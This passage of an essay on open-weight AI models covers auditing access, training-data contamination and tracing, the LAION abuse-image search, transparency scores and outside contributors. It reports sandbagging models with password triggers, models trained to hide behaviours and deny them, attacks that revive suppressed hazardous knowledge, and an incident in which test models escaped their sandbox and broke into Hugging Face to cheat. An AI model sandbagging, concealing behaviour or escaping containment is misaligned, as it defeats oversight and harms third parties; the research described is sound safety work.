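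Other techniques use activations, the numbers a model calculates while it processes an input. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. If the auditor can only query the model, they can only collect examples that do or don't look like flattery. With the activations, they can train a classifier on them to detect whether the user has revealed a political leaning. If no classifier can detect this, the model probably isn't using that information, and the classifiers' failure is better evidence of this than a list of harmless conversations.

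Auditors can also fine-tune the model to find out what it could do if its safeguards failed. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests often leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and a small amount of further training can make it accessible again.

These are good reasons to expect auditors with deeper access to find more problems. But the 2024 paper was a review and didn't compare auditors with different levels of access on the same task. Experiments since then have had more complicated results.

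### Auditors with different levels of access

The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied 65 versions of a small open-weight model. Researchers had used eight methods to try to suppress the models' knowledge of hazardous biology, and the team tried to recover it with five kinds of specially designed prompt and six ways of tampering with the model itself. The better of two fine-tuning methods did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a prompt-based attack on 60 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supplied that attack, and most of the team couldn't see it.

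Two of the five prompt methods used gradients, so an auditor without the weights might have done even worse. Fine-tuning used at most 128 training examples, which seems too few to teach much of a subject, so it probably revealed biology the models still knew instead of teaching it to them again. The experiment covers only one small model and its variants, and larger models may behave differently.

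Fine-tuning was also the most useful tool in an exercise on sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two of them did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a hidden password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

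In the first phase, the auditors could inspect the models' activations but couldn't train the models. After a combined 160 hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly. They were confident that only one of the five was fit to deploy, but that model was a sandbagger. They relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. They also had probes, which are simple classifiers trained to spot deception in a model's activations. The probes would have improved their predictions somewhat, but the auditors didn't trust them enough.

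In the second phase the auditors could train the models, and after another 80 hours they had two out of five right. An improvement of one model is too small to mean much, but the findings about the training itself are more informative. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, although the auditors ran out of time to try it on the test where one of them was cheating. The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a better score after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding something. This matters less to someone who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the higher score is the relevant one either way.

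The advantage of reading a model's internal activity is less clear. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three sets of models. One kept a secret word, another followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and a third acted on the user's gender while denying any knowledge of it. A smaller model then had to guess the secret. The best method was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue. This worked more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender, but not for the secret word. Tools that read the models' activations also helped, but less. This may be partly because a model can refuse a question without using the secret, which leaves little trace of it in the activations.

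An earlier draft of the same study made the white-box tools look better than they were. The researchers had trained two of the three sets of models on almost nothing but the secret, which left unusually obvious traces in the activations. When they added ordinary conversations to the training data, the tools' advantage shrank. Other experiments with artificially trained models could have a similar flaw.

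Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison so far, in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time.

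Using only ordinary chat, the auditor found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many different texts for the tested model to continue, without the usual formatting that marks a conversation. A similar tool for prefilling reached 51.6%. These gains depended on the second model, since the auditor did no better than with chat when it had to write its own prompts for these methods.

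White-box tools helped with only some of the models. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained half of them on documents describing the hidden behaviour and half on example conversations. Among the document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for conversation-trained models with the same weaker training, and made results slightly worse for models with the stronger training. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

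The auditor often failed to act on useful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A white-box tool detected activity related to competitive programming, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool altered the activations to make models more honest, but they reported faults they didn't have. The auditor wasted time on these false reports, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. A more capable auditor might make better use of the same tools. The hidden behaviours were also artificial, and Sheshadri and colleagues think faults that arise naturally in training may be harder to find.

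These experiments don't support the simple claim that auditors need the weights, but they also don't show that ordinary users have enough access. Much of what the researchers call black-box testing lets the auditor control the exact text the model receives, including the start of the model's own answer. A chat page doesn't allow this, and ordinary APIs often don't allow all of it. Someone who can only chat is in roughly the position of the auditor who succeeded 35.5% of the time, but without that auditor's 16 attempts at every model.

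Developers could offer most of the useful controls, including fine-tuning, on their own servers through structured access, but at present they mostly don't. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators often get only black-box access through an API, at the developer's discretion, and access to a model's internal workings remains very limited.

### What the weights leave out

Most people use a model through a product whose developer may have added filters that block dangerous answers, or a search tool that introduces new risks. Tests of downloaded weights miss these additions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that query results accurately reflect how a system behaves in practice, and argues that every audit should include such queries. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe for children should therefore test the deployed version.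 The filters hinder the audit only when the auditor wants to know what the model could do without them, for instance if somebody stole the weights.

Many outsiders also can't afford to run the largest models themselves. This is less of an obstacle now, because companies host open-weight models cheaply, and some of them report output probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues also mention the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar project in Europe, which give researchers free access to the internal activity of widely used open-weight models. Fine-tuning has produced the best results in the experiments so far, but fine-tuning a very large model takes considerably more computing power than querying it.

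Even researchers with a model's weights and enough computing power can misread their results. If the model does well on a test, they need to know whether the test questions were in its training data before they can say it has learned the skill.

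## What does the training data reveal that the model does not?

When a model does well on a test, outsiders who have its weights can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. But they have to search its training data to find out whether the original questions were in it. They also need the data to trace an error to its source, check for illegal material, and study how a model learns. Few developers publish their data, so much of what researchers know about these subjects comes from a handful of open datasets.

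### Test questions in the training data

AI companies test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. Many benchmarks are online, so the programs that collect web pages for training can pick up the questions. Researchers call this contamination. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, estimates that 24% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, appear word for word in the training data of Ai2's OLMo-2, compared with 1% for OLMo-1.

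Other companies' models also tended to do better on the questions found in OLMo-2's data. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.9 points higher on these questions than on the others in science and technology, and 14.2 points higher in the humanities. Meta's data may have contained the same questions, or questions that circulate online may be easier. Nobody outside Meta can check, because the company published the model's weights but not its training data.

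*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed search so far. The search covered Olmo 3, a later model in the same family, and included all of the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. At least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, were in the data word for word. Ai2 had reported the model's score on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error.

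They also looked for training examples that pose the same problem in different words. For example, one benchmark question asks for a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written program that does the same job. Software picked out the training passages closest in meaning to each question, and an AI model judged whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. The model found a match for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 75.9% of those in CodeForces, a harder test. When the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand, they found that the model had wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that didn't match. Even a low error rate can still produce false matches when the model makes hundreds of comparisons for each problem, so the totals depend heavily on a second check by a stronger model.

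Developers usually remove test questions from training data by looking for shared strings of text, which doesn't work well on reworded problems. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Ai2 had described, and none removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

To see whether such matches raise scores, the team trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the other half. The model did no better on a separate set of detective puzzles, which suggests that it had learned to do MuSR questions without getting better at reasoning in general. This evidence is weak, though, because Olmo scored close to chance on the puzzles throughout.

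The team then tested a more realistic number of duplicates. They put four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR questions into a set of 10,000 training examples, which matched their estimate of how often such duplicates occur naturally. Three models trained on this set scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the remaining MuSR questions than models trained without the duplicates. The number was still large in one respect, since the duplicates made up 5% of the training examples. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped.

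Benchmark scores can overstate how well a model would handle unfamiliar problems, by an amount that varies from test to test. Spiesberger and colleagues stress that the gains in scores are real but partly shallow. If a model's training data is secret, outsiders can't estimate how much of its score to discount.

### Where an answer came from

If a model gives a false answer, its training data may contain the source of the mistake. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with everything the model was trained on, which for the largest model is 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

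Reading through the data each time would take too long, so Ai2 builds an index in advance. The index lists every position in the data, in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. This puts copies of a phrase next to each other, so a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the range it has to search, which takes about forty steps even with trillions of positions. The tool finds the longest phrase starting at each point in the model's answer that occurs word for word in the data. It keeps the longest and most unusual of these phrases, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and puts the documents most relevant to the whole conversation first.

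In one example, an OLMo model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool found the phrase in several documents, and users could follow a link to the original web page and judge how reliable it was. A line from a story the model wrote in the style of Tolkien also appeared in fan fiction about *The Hobbit*. One step of the model's solution to a problem from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was in the training data word for word.

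Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. The model may have learned the same thing elsewhere, and some matches are only loosely related. In an early version, a human judge gave the top-ranked documents an average relevance score of 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3. The tool also misses sources the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored about 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source highly.

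Biased answers would probably be harder to trace to training data than false ones. A model may pick up a prejudice from thousands of documents that share no distinctive phrase, so a search for exact wording would miss them. Another method, influence functions, uses gradients to estimate how much each training example affected an answer, but it needs too much computing power for trillions of tokens. The most direct way to show that particular data causes a behaviour is to change the data and retrain the model.

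### How a model learns and forgets a fact

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) did roughly this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, the OLMo experiment mentioned earlier. They had GPT-4 write passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that the facts could not have appeared in OLMo's earlier training data. Then they resumed training from saved OLMo checkpoints on the original data, replacing a small part of it with the invented passages.

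Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 training steps apart. Others appeared ten times in different words, and the rest appeared only once. After every step, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the right endings of 1,800 sentences about the invented facts. Some of these sentences came straight from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements.

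Each time the model met a passage, the probability of the right ending jumped and then began to fall. Chang and colleagues measured the forgetting as the share of the gain that was left after *t* further steps:

R(*t*) = (ℓ(*t*) − ℓ(before)) / (ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability, "before" is the moment just before the model first met the fact, and "peak" is the high point soon after it last did. R starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the model has lost everything it gained. It fell according to a power law, which means quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

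Repeating a passage verbatim produced larger gains than paraphrasing it but also faster forgetting, so after 2,000 steps the two had about the same effect. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each passage than the 1-billion-parameter one, but checkpoints from late in training learned new facts no better than those from the middle. Chang and colleagues suggest that models trained on more data recall more facts mainly because that data contains more facts and repeats them more often. This would also explain why models are bad at obscure facts, since a model may forget one mention before training reaches the next.

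The experiment used small models and invented facts, and the explanation of why obscure facts are hard is still a hypothesis. But other researchers can test that hypothesis because Ai2 published the training data, the order in which it was used and the model's checkpoints.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled it for research, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse material. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how he searched for it.

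Looking for such images is illegal, so Thiel had to find them without seeing them. LAION had already used software to label images that were probably sexual, and he began with those. He sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection then checked the matches. Thiel used the confirmed ones to find similar entries in the dataset, and ran those through the same process. He found more than 3,000 suspected cases, about a third of which were confirmed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024).

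In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel said that about 30% of the links he checked no longer worked, and guessed that the dataset had contained two to five times as much as he found.

LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing the old one with 16.2 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and a further list from Thiel. LAION (2024) reported removing 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had confirmed, and called this a strict upper bound on the amount of abuse material in the dataset known to those organisations. The check could have missed images the organisations had never seen, as well as known images that had been changed even slightly, because LAION used exact fingerprints.

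Cleaning an open dataset can reveal what was removed, because anyone who still has the old version can compare it with the new one. If LAION had removed only the illegal links, the comparison would have produced a list of links to abuse images. LAION hid those links by also deleting about 65 million other entries that its filters flagged as suspicious.

The models were harder to deal with than the data. Thiel wanted developers to withdraw models trained on the old dataset, and Runway ML stopped distributing an older version of Stable Diffusion around the time of the re-release, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that Stability AI said it had filtered LAION's data before training on it. Thiel told Hendrix that the earliest models had used the sexual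 material too. They may have been talking about different versions. LAION's list can't settle the question, because it includes any material that a developer filtered out before training.

Publishing the data made the discovery possible, but not quick. Axios reported that developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April, eight months before Thiel's report. Someone with the right tools and legal permission still had to do the search.

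Authors can search an open dataset for their own books. If the data is secret, they may have to sue the developer to find out whether it used their work.

### Why open datasets look worse

Most of the known scandals about training data involve open datasets, but researchers can only find faults in data they can search. Privacy researchers, for example, have found personal information in CommonPool, another open collection of images. Thiel expected people to blame open models for what he found, and he suspects that closed models have the same problem to varying degrees.

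Suppose half of all large web datasets contain illegal images, and a careful search finds them in four out of five of the datasets that do. If researchers search an open dataset and find nothing, the chance that it contains such images falls from 50% to about 17%. If nobody can search a closed dataset, the chance stays at 50%. Its developer may have filtered the data very thoroughly, but years without a scandal are not evidence of that.

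This gives developers an incentive to keep their training data secret. Ai2 published its data, and researchers used it to show that one of its benchmark scores was unreliable. A company that had made the same mistake with unpublished data would have kept its score and its reputation. Spiesberger and colleagues make this point about their own findings, and say it would be unfair to assume that Olmo's data is unusually contaminated. Similarly, Thiel noticed that later versions of Stable Diffusion used more carefully chosen data, but their makers revealed less about it.

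### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies reveal about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how the company built the model, the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

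The average final score was about 40 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed the least. They earned 31% of the available points for explaining how they acquired their data and only 15% for describing its properties, such as its size, its mix of languages and whether outsiders could see it. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for describing these properties.

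| Company | Main model's weights public? | Total score | Points for data acquisition | Points for data properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | No | 72 | 58% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | 66 | 92% | 0% |
| OpenAI | No | 35 | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | Yes | 32 | 17% | 20% |
| Meta | Yes | 31 | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba | Yes | 26 | 17% | 20% |
| xAI | No | 14 | 0% | 0% |

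Developers that publish their weights scored higher on average, but mainly because of IBM and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, disclosed how much data they had used and almost nothing else about its properties. Only IBM described its data well enough for others to recreate it and gave outside parties access to it, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). No company, including IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

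The Index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The 17-point fall doesn't measure how much less companies disclose, because the researchers made the test harder in 2025 and added some secretive companies. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 36 were modified and 55 were new. In 2024 every company had also written its own report, which tends to raise scores because the reports can include information that was not public before.

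The evidence of a decline is better in particular cases. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. The share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Companies also earn points on the Index for making a statement, and they can write what the scorers want to see, a weakness that Nguyen's argument about public scores would predict. Wan and colleagues gave companies sample answers in 2025, and almost all of IBM's answers followed their format. This doesn't make IBM's answers false, but it makes a high score less reassuring.

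### The reasons for secrecy

Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A company that expects to be sued has a motive to say little, even if it believes it acted legally. But the risk of lawsuits is a poor reason for the public to accept this secrecy, because accepting it would protect the companies with the most to hide.

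The companies talk more about competition. Anthropic cited protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property as its reason on 27 of the 100 indicators. A rival could learn a lot from a detailed account of how a company selects and mixes its data, but much less from a list of the main sources.

Google also cited data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material that a developer will later train on. An attacker who knows which websites the developer uses can target them. A developer can publish details of its data and still partly protect what it has already collected. In 2023 LAION recorded a fingerprint of each image in its dataset, so that users could detect when someone had replaced the image behind a link. Fingerprints don't protect pages that a developer has yet to collect.

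Privacy may be the best reason to withhold the training data itself, although the explanations that Wan and colleagues quote are about business and security. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace makes personal information in OLMo's training data easier to find. Privacy is a much weaker reason for refusing to describe the data, because a company can name its largest sources and say how much of the text is in each language without revealing anything about a particular person.

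## What do outside contributors add to an open model?

Outside researchers found test questions in Olmo 3's training data, an error that Ai2 then fixed. Outsiders can also build safeguards for an open model, develop tools for studying it and adapt it to languages that its developer neglected. Occasionally they help decide what goes into a model before it is trained. These contributors need different things from the developer. Checking Olmo 3 required its training data, whereas teaching a model a new language may require only the weights.

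### Finding faults and building tools

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, went through the most cited papers on eight families of open-weight models. They found 258, published between 2019 and 2024, that needed the weights and could not have been done through a company's API. Of these, 67% fine-tuned a model and 27% examined its internal workings. In a smaller sample of 137 papers that used closed models, researchers almost always just sent prompts and studied the answers. The 258 papers were chosen because they needed weights, so the percentages don't measure how common such work is in AI research generally.

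Some of these papers exposed faults. One team designed images that controlled a model's output more than 80% of the time. Depending on the image, the model wrote text of the attacker's choice, ignored its safeguards, stated a falsehood or leaked information from the conversation. Another team found that a minor edit to one layer of a model could lead it to give harmful answers about subjects as different as biotechnology and finance, which matters to any company that adapts an open model for its own use.

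Other researchers used open models to develop better training methods and to study how models work. A group from the University of Virginia and Princeton found a simpler way to calculate the reward when training a model to behave as people prefer. On two open models, it beat rival methods and took less computing power. Miller and colleagues judge that the group could not have done this through an API. Another team did interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its answers, and worked out how a standard building block of language models contributes to their predictions. Once researchers publish such methods, developers of closed models can use them too.

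*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety, argues that safety depends on the whole product at least as much as on the model. On this view, the many companies that build products from open models need shared safeguards, and an open community is well placed to supply them. It has supplied few so far, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) found only limited research on safety tools designed for open-weight models.

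### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate an attack by closed models. OpenAI (2026) was testing the attacking models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to find and exploit software flaws. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, OpenAI had weakened their refusals and left out the filters it uses in its products.

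The test environment had no direct access to the internet, but the models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might host the solutions to the test. Both companies concluded that the models were trying to cheat.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the defence on 16 July, when the company did not yet know whose models had attacked it. Its monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion. To find out what the intruder had done, staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried other companies' frontier models, through APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker.

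Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They reconstructed the attack in hours, when they would normally have expected it to take days. Running the model themselves also meant they didn't have to send the attacker's data, or the passwords and keys it contained, to another company.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a fuller reconstruction that Hugging Face published later, covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The investigators used open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the intruder's encrypted commands. The intruder reached internal systems and stole credentials, but the only customer content it opened was five datasets that seemed connected with the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it hosts for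 the public. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, and later brought in two outside organisations to assess their behaviour.

People drew different lessons from the episode. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that American companies should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told her that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission", though he has a commercial interest in this view because his company's business depends on open models. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, pointed out that an American ban on Chinese models would have taken away the model that worked.

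Hugging Face was more cautious in its own statement. It advised defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to check it, before an attack happens, but added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

That seems right, because a closed provider could have avoided the refusals by approving Hugging Face in advance. OpenAI did this afterwards by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider use of its models for security work. But many organisations won't think of applying until they are under attack, and those that do would still have to send their secrets to the provider. On the other hand, Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to run a large model at short notice, which a small firm might not. It also needed only the weights of GLM-5.2, so the episode is not evidence for publishing training data.

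### Neglected languages

Researchers have often used open weights to improve a model's ability in a particular language. Miller and colleagues describe one team that trained GPT-2 further on a large amount of Spanish text and another that trained Llama 2 further on Chinese instructions. These efforts narrowed the gap with English at the time. But Spanish and Chinese have hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of text online, so companies had commercial reasons to serve them eventually. Open models matter more to speakers of less common languages, who can't expect companies to serve them.

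Three Swiss public institutions developed the model Apertus: the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They publish its weights, data and full training recipe. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, they trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens, 40% of them in languages other than English. Estimates for other current models are around 10%. The data includes Swiss German and Romansh, a language of the Swiss Alps.

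Outsiders have started to build on the Swiss model Apertus. Ibrahim (2026) reported in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that AI Singapore chose it as the basis for a version of SEA-LION, its family of models for South-East Asian languages, partly because Apertus is fully open. The migration office of Ticino, an Italian-speaking canton, has also found a use for Apertus.

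How well Apertus serves small languages is harder to judge. Its training data covers more than 1,800 languages, but a model can be trained on some text in a language without learning to use it well. Weeks after the launch, some users called the model "unusable". Version 1.5, released in July 2026, has narrowed the gap with its rivals but is still weak at important tasks. People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but the download count doesn't measure whether Romansh speakers found it useful.

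The evidence is clearer that outside contributors can adapt an open model to a subject. Researchers at Ohio State University built a chemistry dataset and fine-tuned several open models on it. Miller and colleagues report that one of these models did better than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. A small group with good data can evidently produce a model that beats a much larger general one in a narrow field. The same approach might work for a small language if its speakers can collect enough text.

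### Deciding what goes into a model

People who adapt a finished model inherit most of its developer's choices. The BigScience project instead let outsiders help develop its model, BLOOM. Volunteers from over 70 countries and 250 institutions trained the model and made ROOTS, its training dataset. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) calls the project the largest open collaboration in AI up to that time. BLOOM came out in July 2022 with 176 billion parameters, about the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3, which showed that volunteers spread across many institutions could make a model on the scale of a leading company's.

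In the terms Seger and colleagues use, BigScience democratised the development of a model more than its governance. Its volunteers chose themselves, and most people have neither the skills nor the spare time to join such a project, so the volunteers did not show that the public could govern a model.

Outsiders have a smaller role in Apertus than they had in BigScience. The three institutions behind Apertus decide what goes into it. They answer to the Swiss authorities, a kind of public control that BigScience lacked. Hack Apertus, a series of events for outside contributors, began in October 2026 with an online hackathon open to anyone in the world. Participants build prototypes and find uses for the finished model, so they join after the main decisions about its data.

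One reason may be the computing power that training requires. CSCS trained Apertus on its Alps supercomputer, using up to 4,096 chips at once (CSCS, 2026). Volunteers can collect and check text from home, but they can't supply a machine like that, and whoever does will probably make the final decisions about the model.

### How far the comparison with open-source software holds

Each step in finding and fixing a flaw is harder with an open model than with open-source software, though many people expect both to become safer for the same reason. Programmers call the idea Linus's law, after the creator of Linux: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." With software, someone reads the program, notices a faulty line and suggests a correction. The maintainers test it and publish an update, and users install the update.

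Nobody can find a fault in a model by reading its weights, because they are billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. A programmer, by contrast, can read ordinary code and see that it doesn't check a password. To find a model's faults, outsiders have to test it or analyse its internal activity, and even then they may learn only that it misbehaves in certain situations.

A fault in a model may also have no simple fix. The developer can train the model not to give a particular bad answer, but this may leave the underlying knowledge in place or change the model's behaviour elsewhere. Small changes can have wide effects, as in the experiment where editing one layer produced harmful answers on several subjects. A filter is easier to add, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave it out.

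The last step is to get the correction to users, and developers can't force people to update an open model. The same is true of open-source software, and many computers run old versions for years. Most users of a program at least want its security fixes, because the flaws put them in danger. But if the flaw is that a model will help plan a crime, the people whose copies most need replacing would rather keep the old version. Many people also use altered copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, found a growing layer of developers who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. When the original developer corrects a model, each of them has to redo those changes on the new version or leave users with the fault.

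The comparison works much better for the other parts of an open-source model. Outsiders can read training code and search training data, and a developer can correct both before training the next version. Ai2 made such a correction after the contamination study. But Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### Who contributes

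Linus's law also assumes that many people inspect the work. Osborne and colleagues examined 348,181 models on Hugging Face and found that more than 70% had no downloads, while 1% accounted for 99% of downloads. In a network of about 100,000 developers, 89% had not worked with anyone else on a model. Earlier research they cite found an average of 1.18 developers per model, although a few models, including BLOOM, had up to 20. It also found that model developers mostly worked on improving performance, whereas software maintainers concentrate on fixing bugs and adding features.

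These figures make open models look more neglected than they are. Attention is very uneven in open-source software too, and a lack of inspection hardly matters for a model that nobody uses. Someone who finds a fault in a popular model may publish it in a paper rather than on the model's Hugging Face page.

Most people who write such papers are professionals. Nearly 90% of the papers in Miller and colleagues' sample had authors at universities and about half had authors at companies; many had both. American organisations contributed to 64% of the papers and Chinese ones to 38%. Academics may be overrepresented, since companies often don't publish their research.

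Two larger studies measured how much researchers depend on open weights. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, searched 74,029 papers on language technology. Of those published since 2023, 53.6% used an open-weight model and 47.8% used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million papers from all fields. Of those from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of language models, 44.0% used an open-weight one. The share was 87.2% among papers that used several families, but many of those compared models and would have included an open one for completeness.

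Neither study counts safety research separately, so we can't use them to estimate how much of it would stop without open weights. But researchers who rely on closed models can lose access to them. Dong and colleagues found that 71.6% of the papers using closed models relied on at least one version that the provider had since marked for retirement, and about a third relied on one that it had already shut down. For 1,348 papers, none of the closed models they used from the three companies was still available.

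Researchers usually study small open models. The median model in Dong and colleagues' data had 8 billion parameters, about 1/350 as many as Kimi K3. The faults researchers find in small models, and the safety methods they develop on them, may not carry over to the largest ones.

Researchers may also choose open models for reasons unrelated to openness. Dunivin found that Chinese model families made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices in papers that used a single family, and that researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model. Price, language and availability could explain much of this. A researcher who picks a model because it is cheap can still find faults in it, but might switch if the best cheap model were closed.

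### When openness fails to deliver

Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, borrow ideas from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who operate it. They separate three things people call openness: the properties of a release, such as its licence and the files it contains; what people can do with it, such as study or modify the model; and the effect people hope for, such as greater independence. Openness fails when a release has the right properties but people can't act on them, or when they act and the effect doesn't follow.

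Their example is an imaginary organisation that publishes the weights, code and data of a model for a minority dialect. It hopes that local teachers and officials will adapt the model and depend less on outsiders. The release might satisfy every formal definition of openness and still achieve nothing:

- The teachers may not know that "open source" means they are allowed to change the model.
- They may be unable to pay for the computing power, or to follow technical discussions that never take place in their dialect.
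- Someone else may own the training data and refuse to publish later versions.
- The community may adapt the model once and then lack the money and staff to maintain it.

Paris and Rismani recommend judging a release by the people it is meant for, and reassessing it over time. They give no measurements, but the advice fits the real cases. AI Singapore had the expertise to adapt Apertus for its own purposes. A school in a Romansh-speaking village has the same legal rights over the model but probably couldn't do much with them.

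### Do companies gain unpaid labour?

Critics quoted by Osborne and colleagues complain that companies release weights partly to benefit from crowdsourced work. If volunteers find a better way to fine-tune a company's open model, the company can use it in a closed product without owing them anything.

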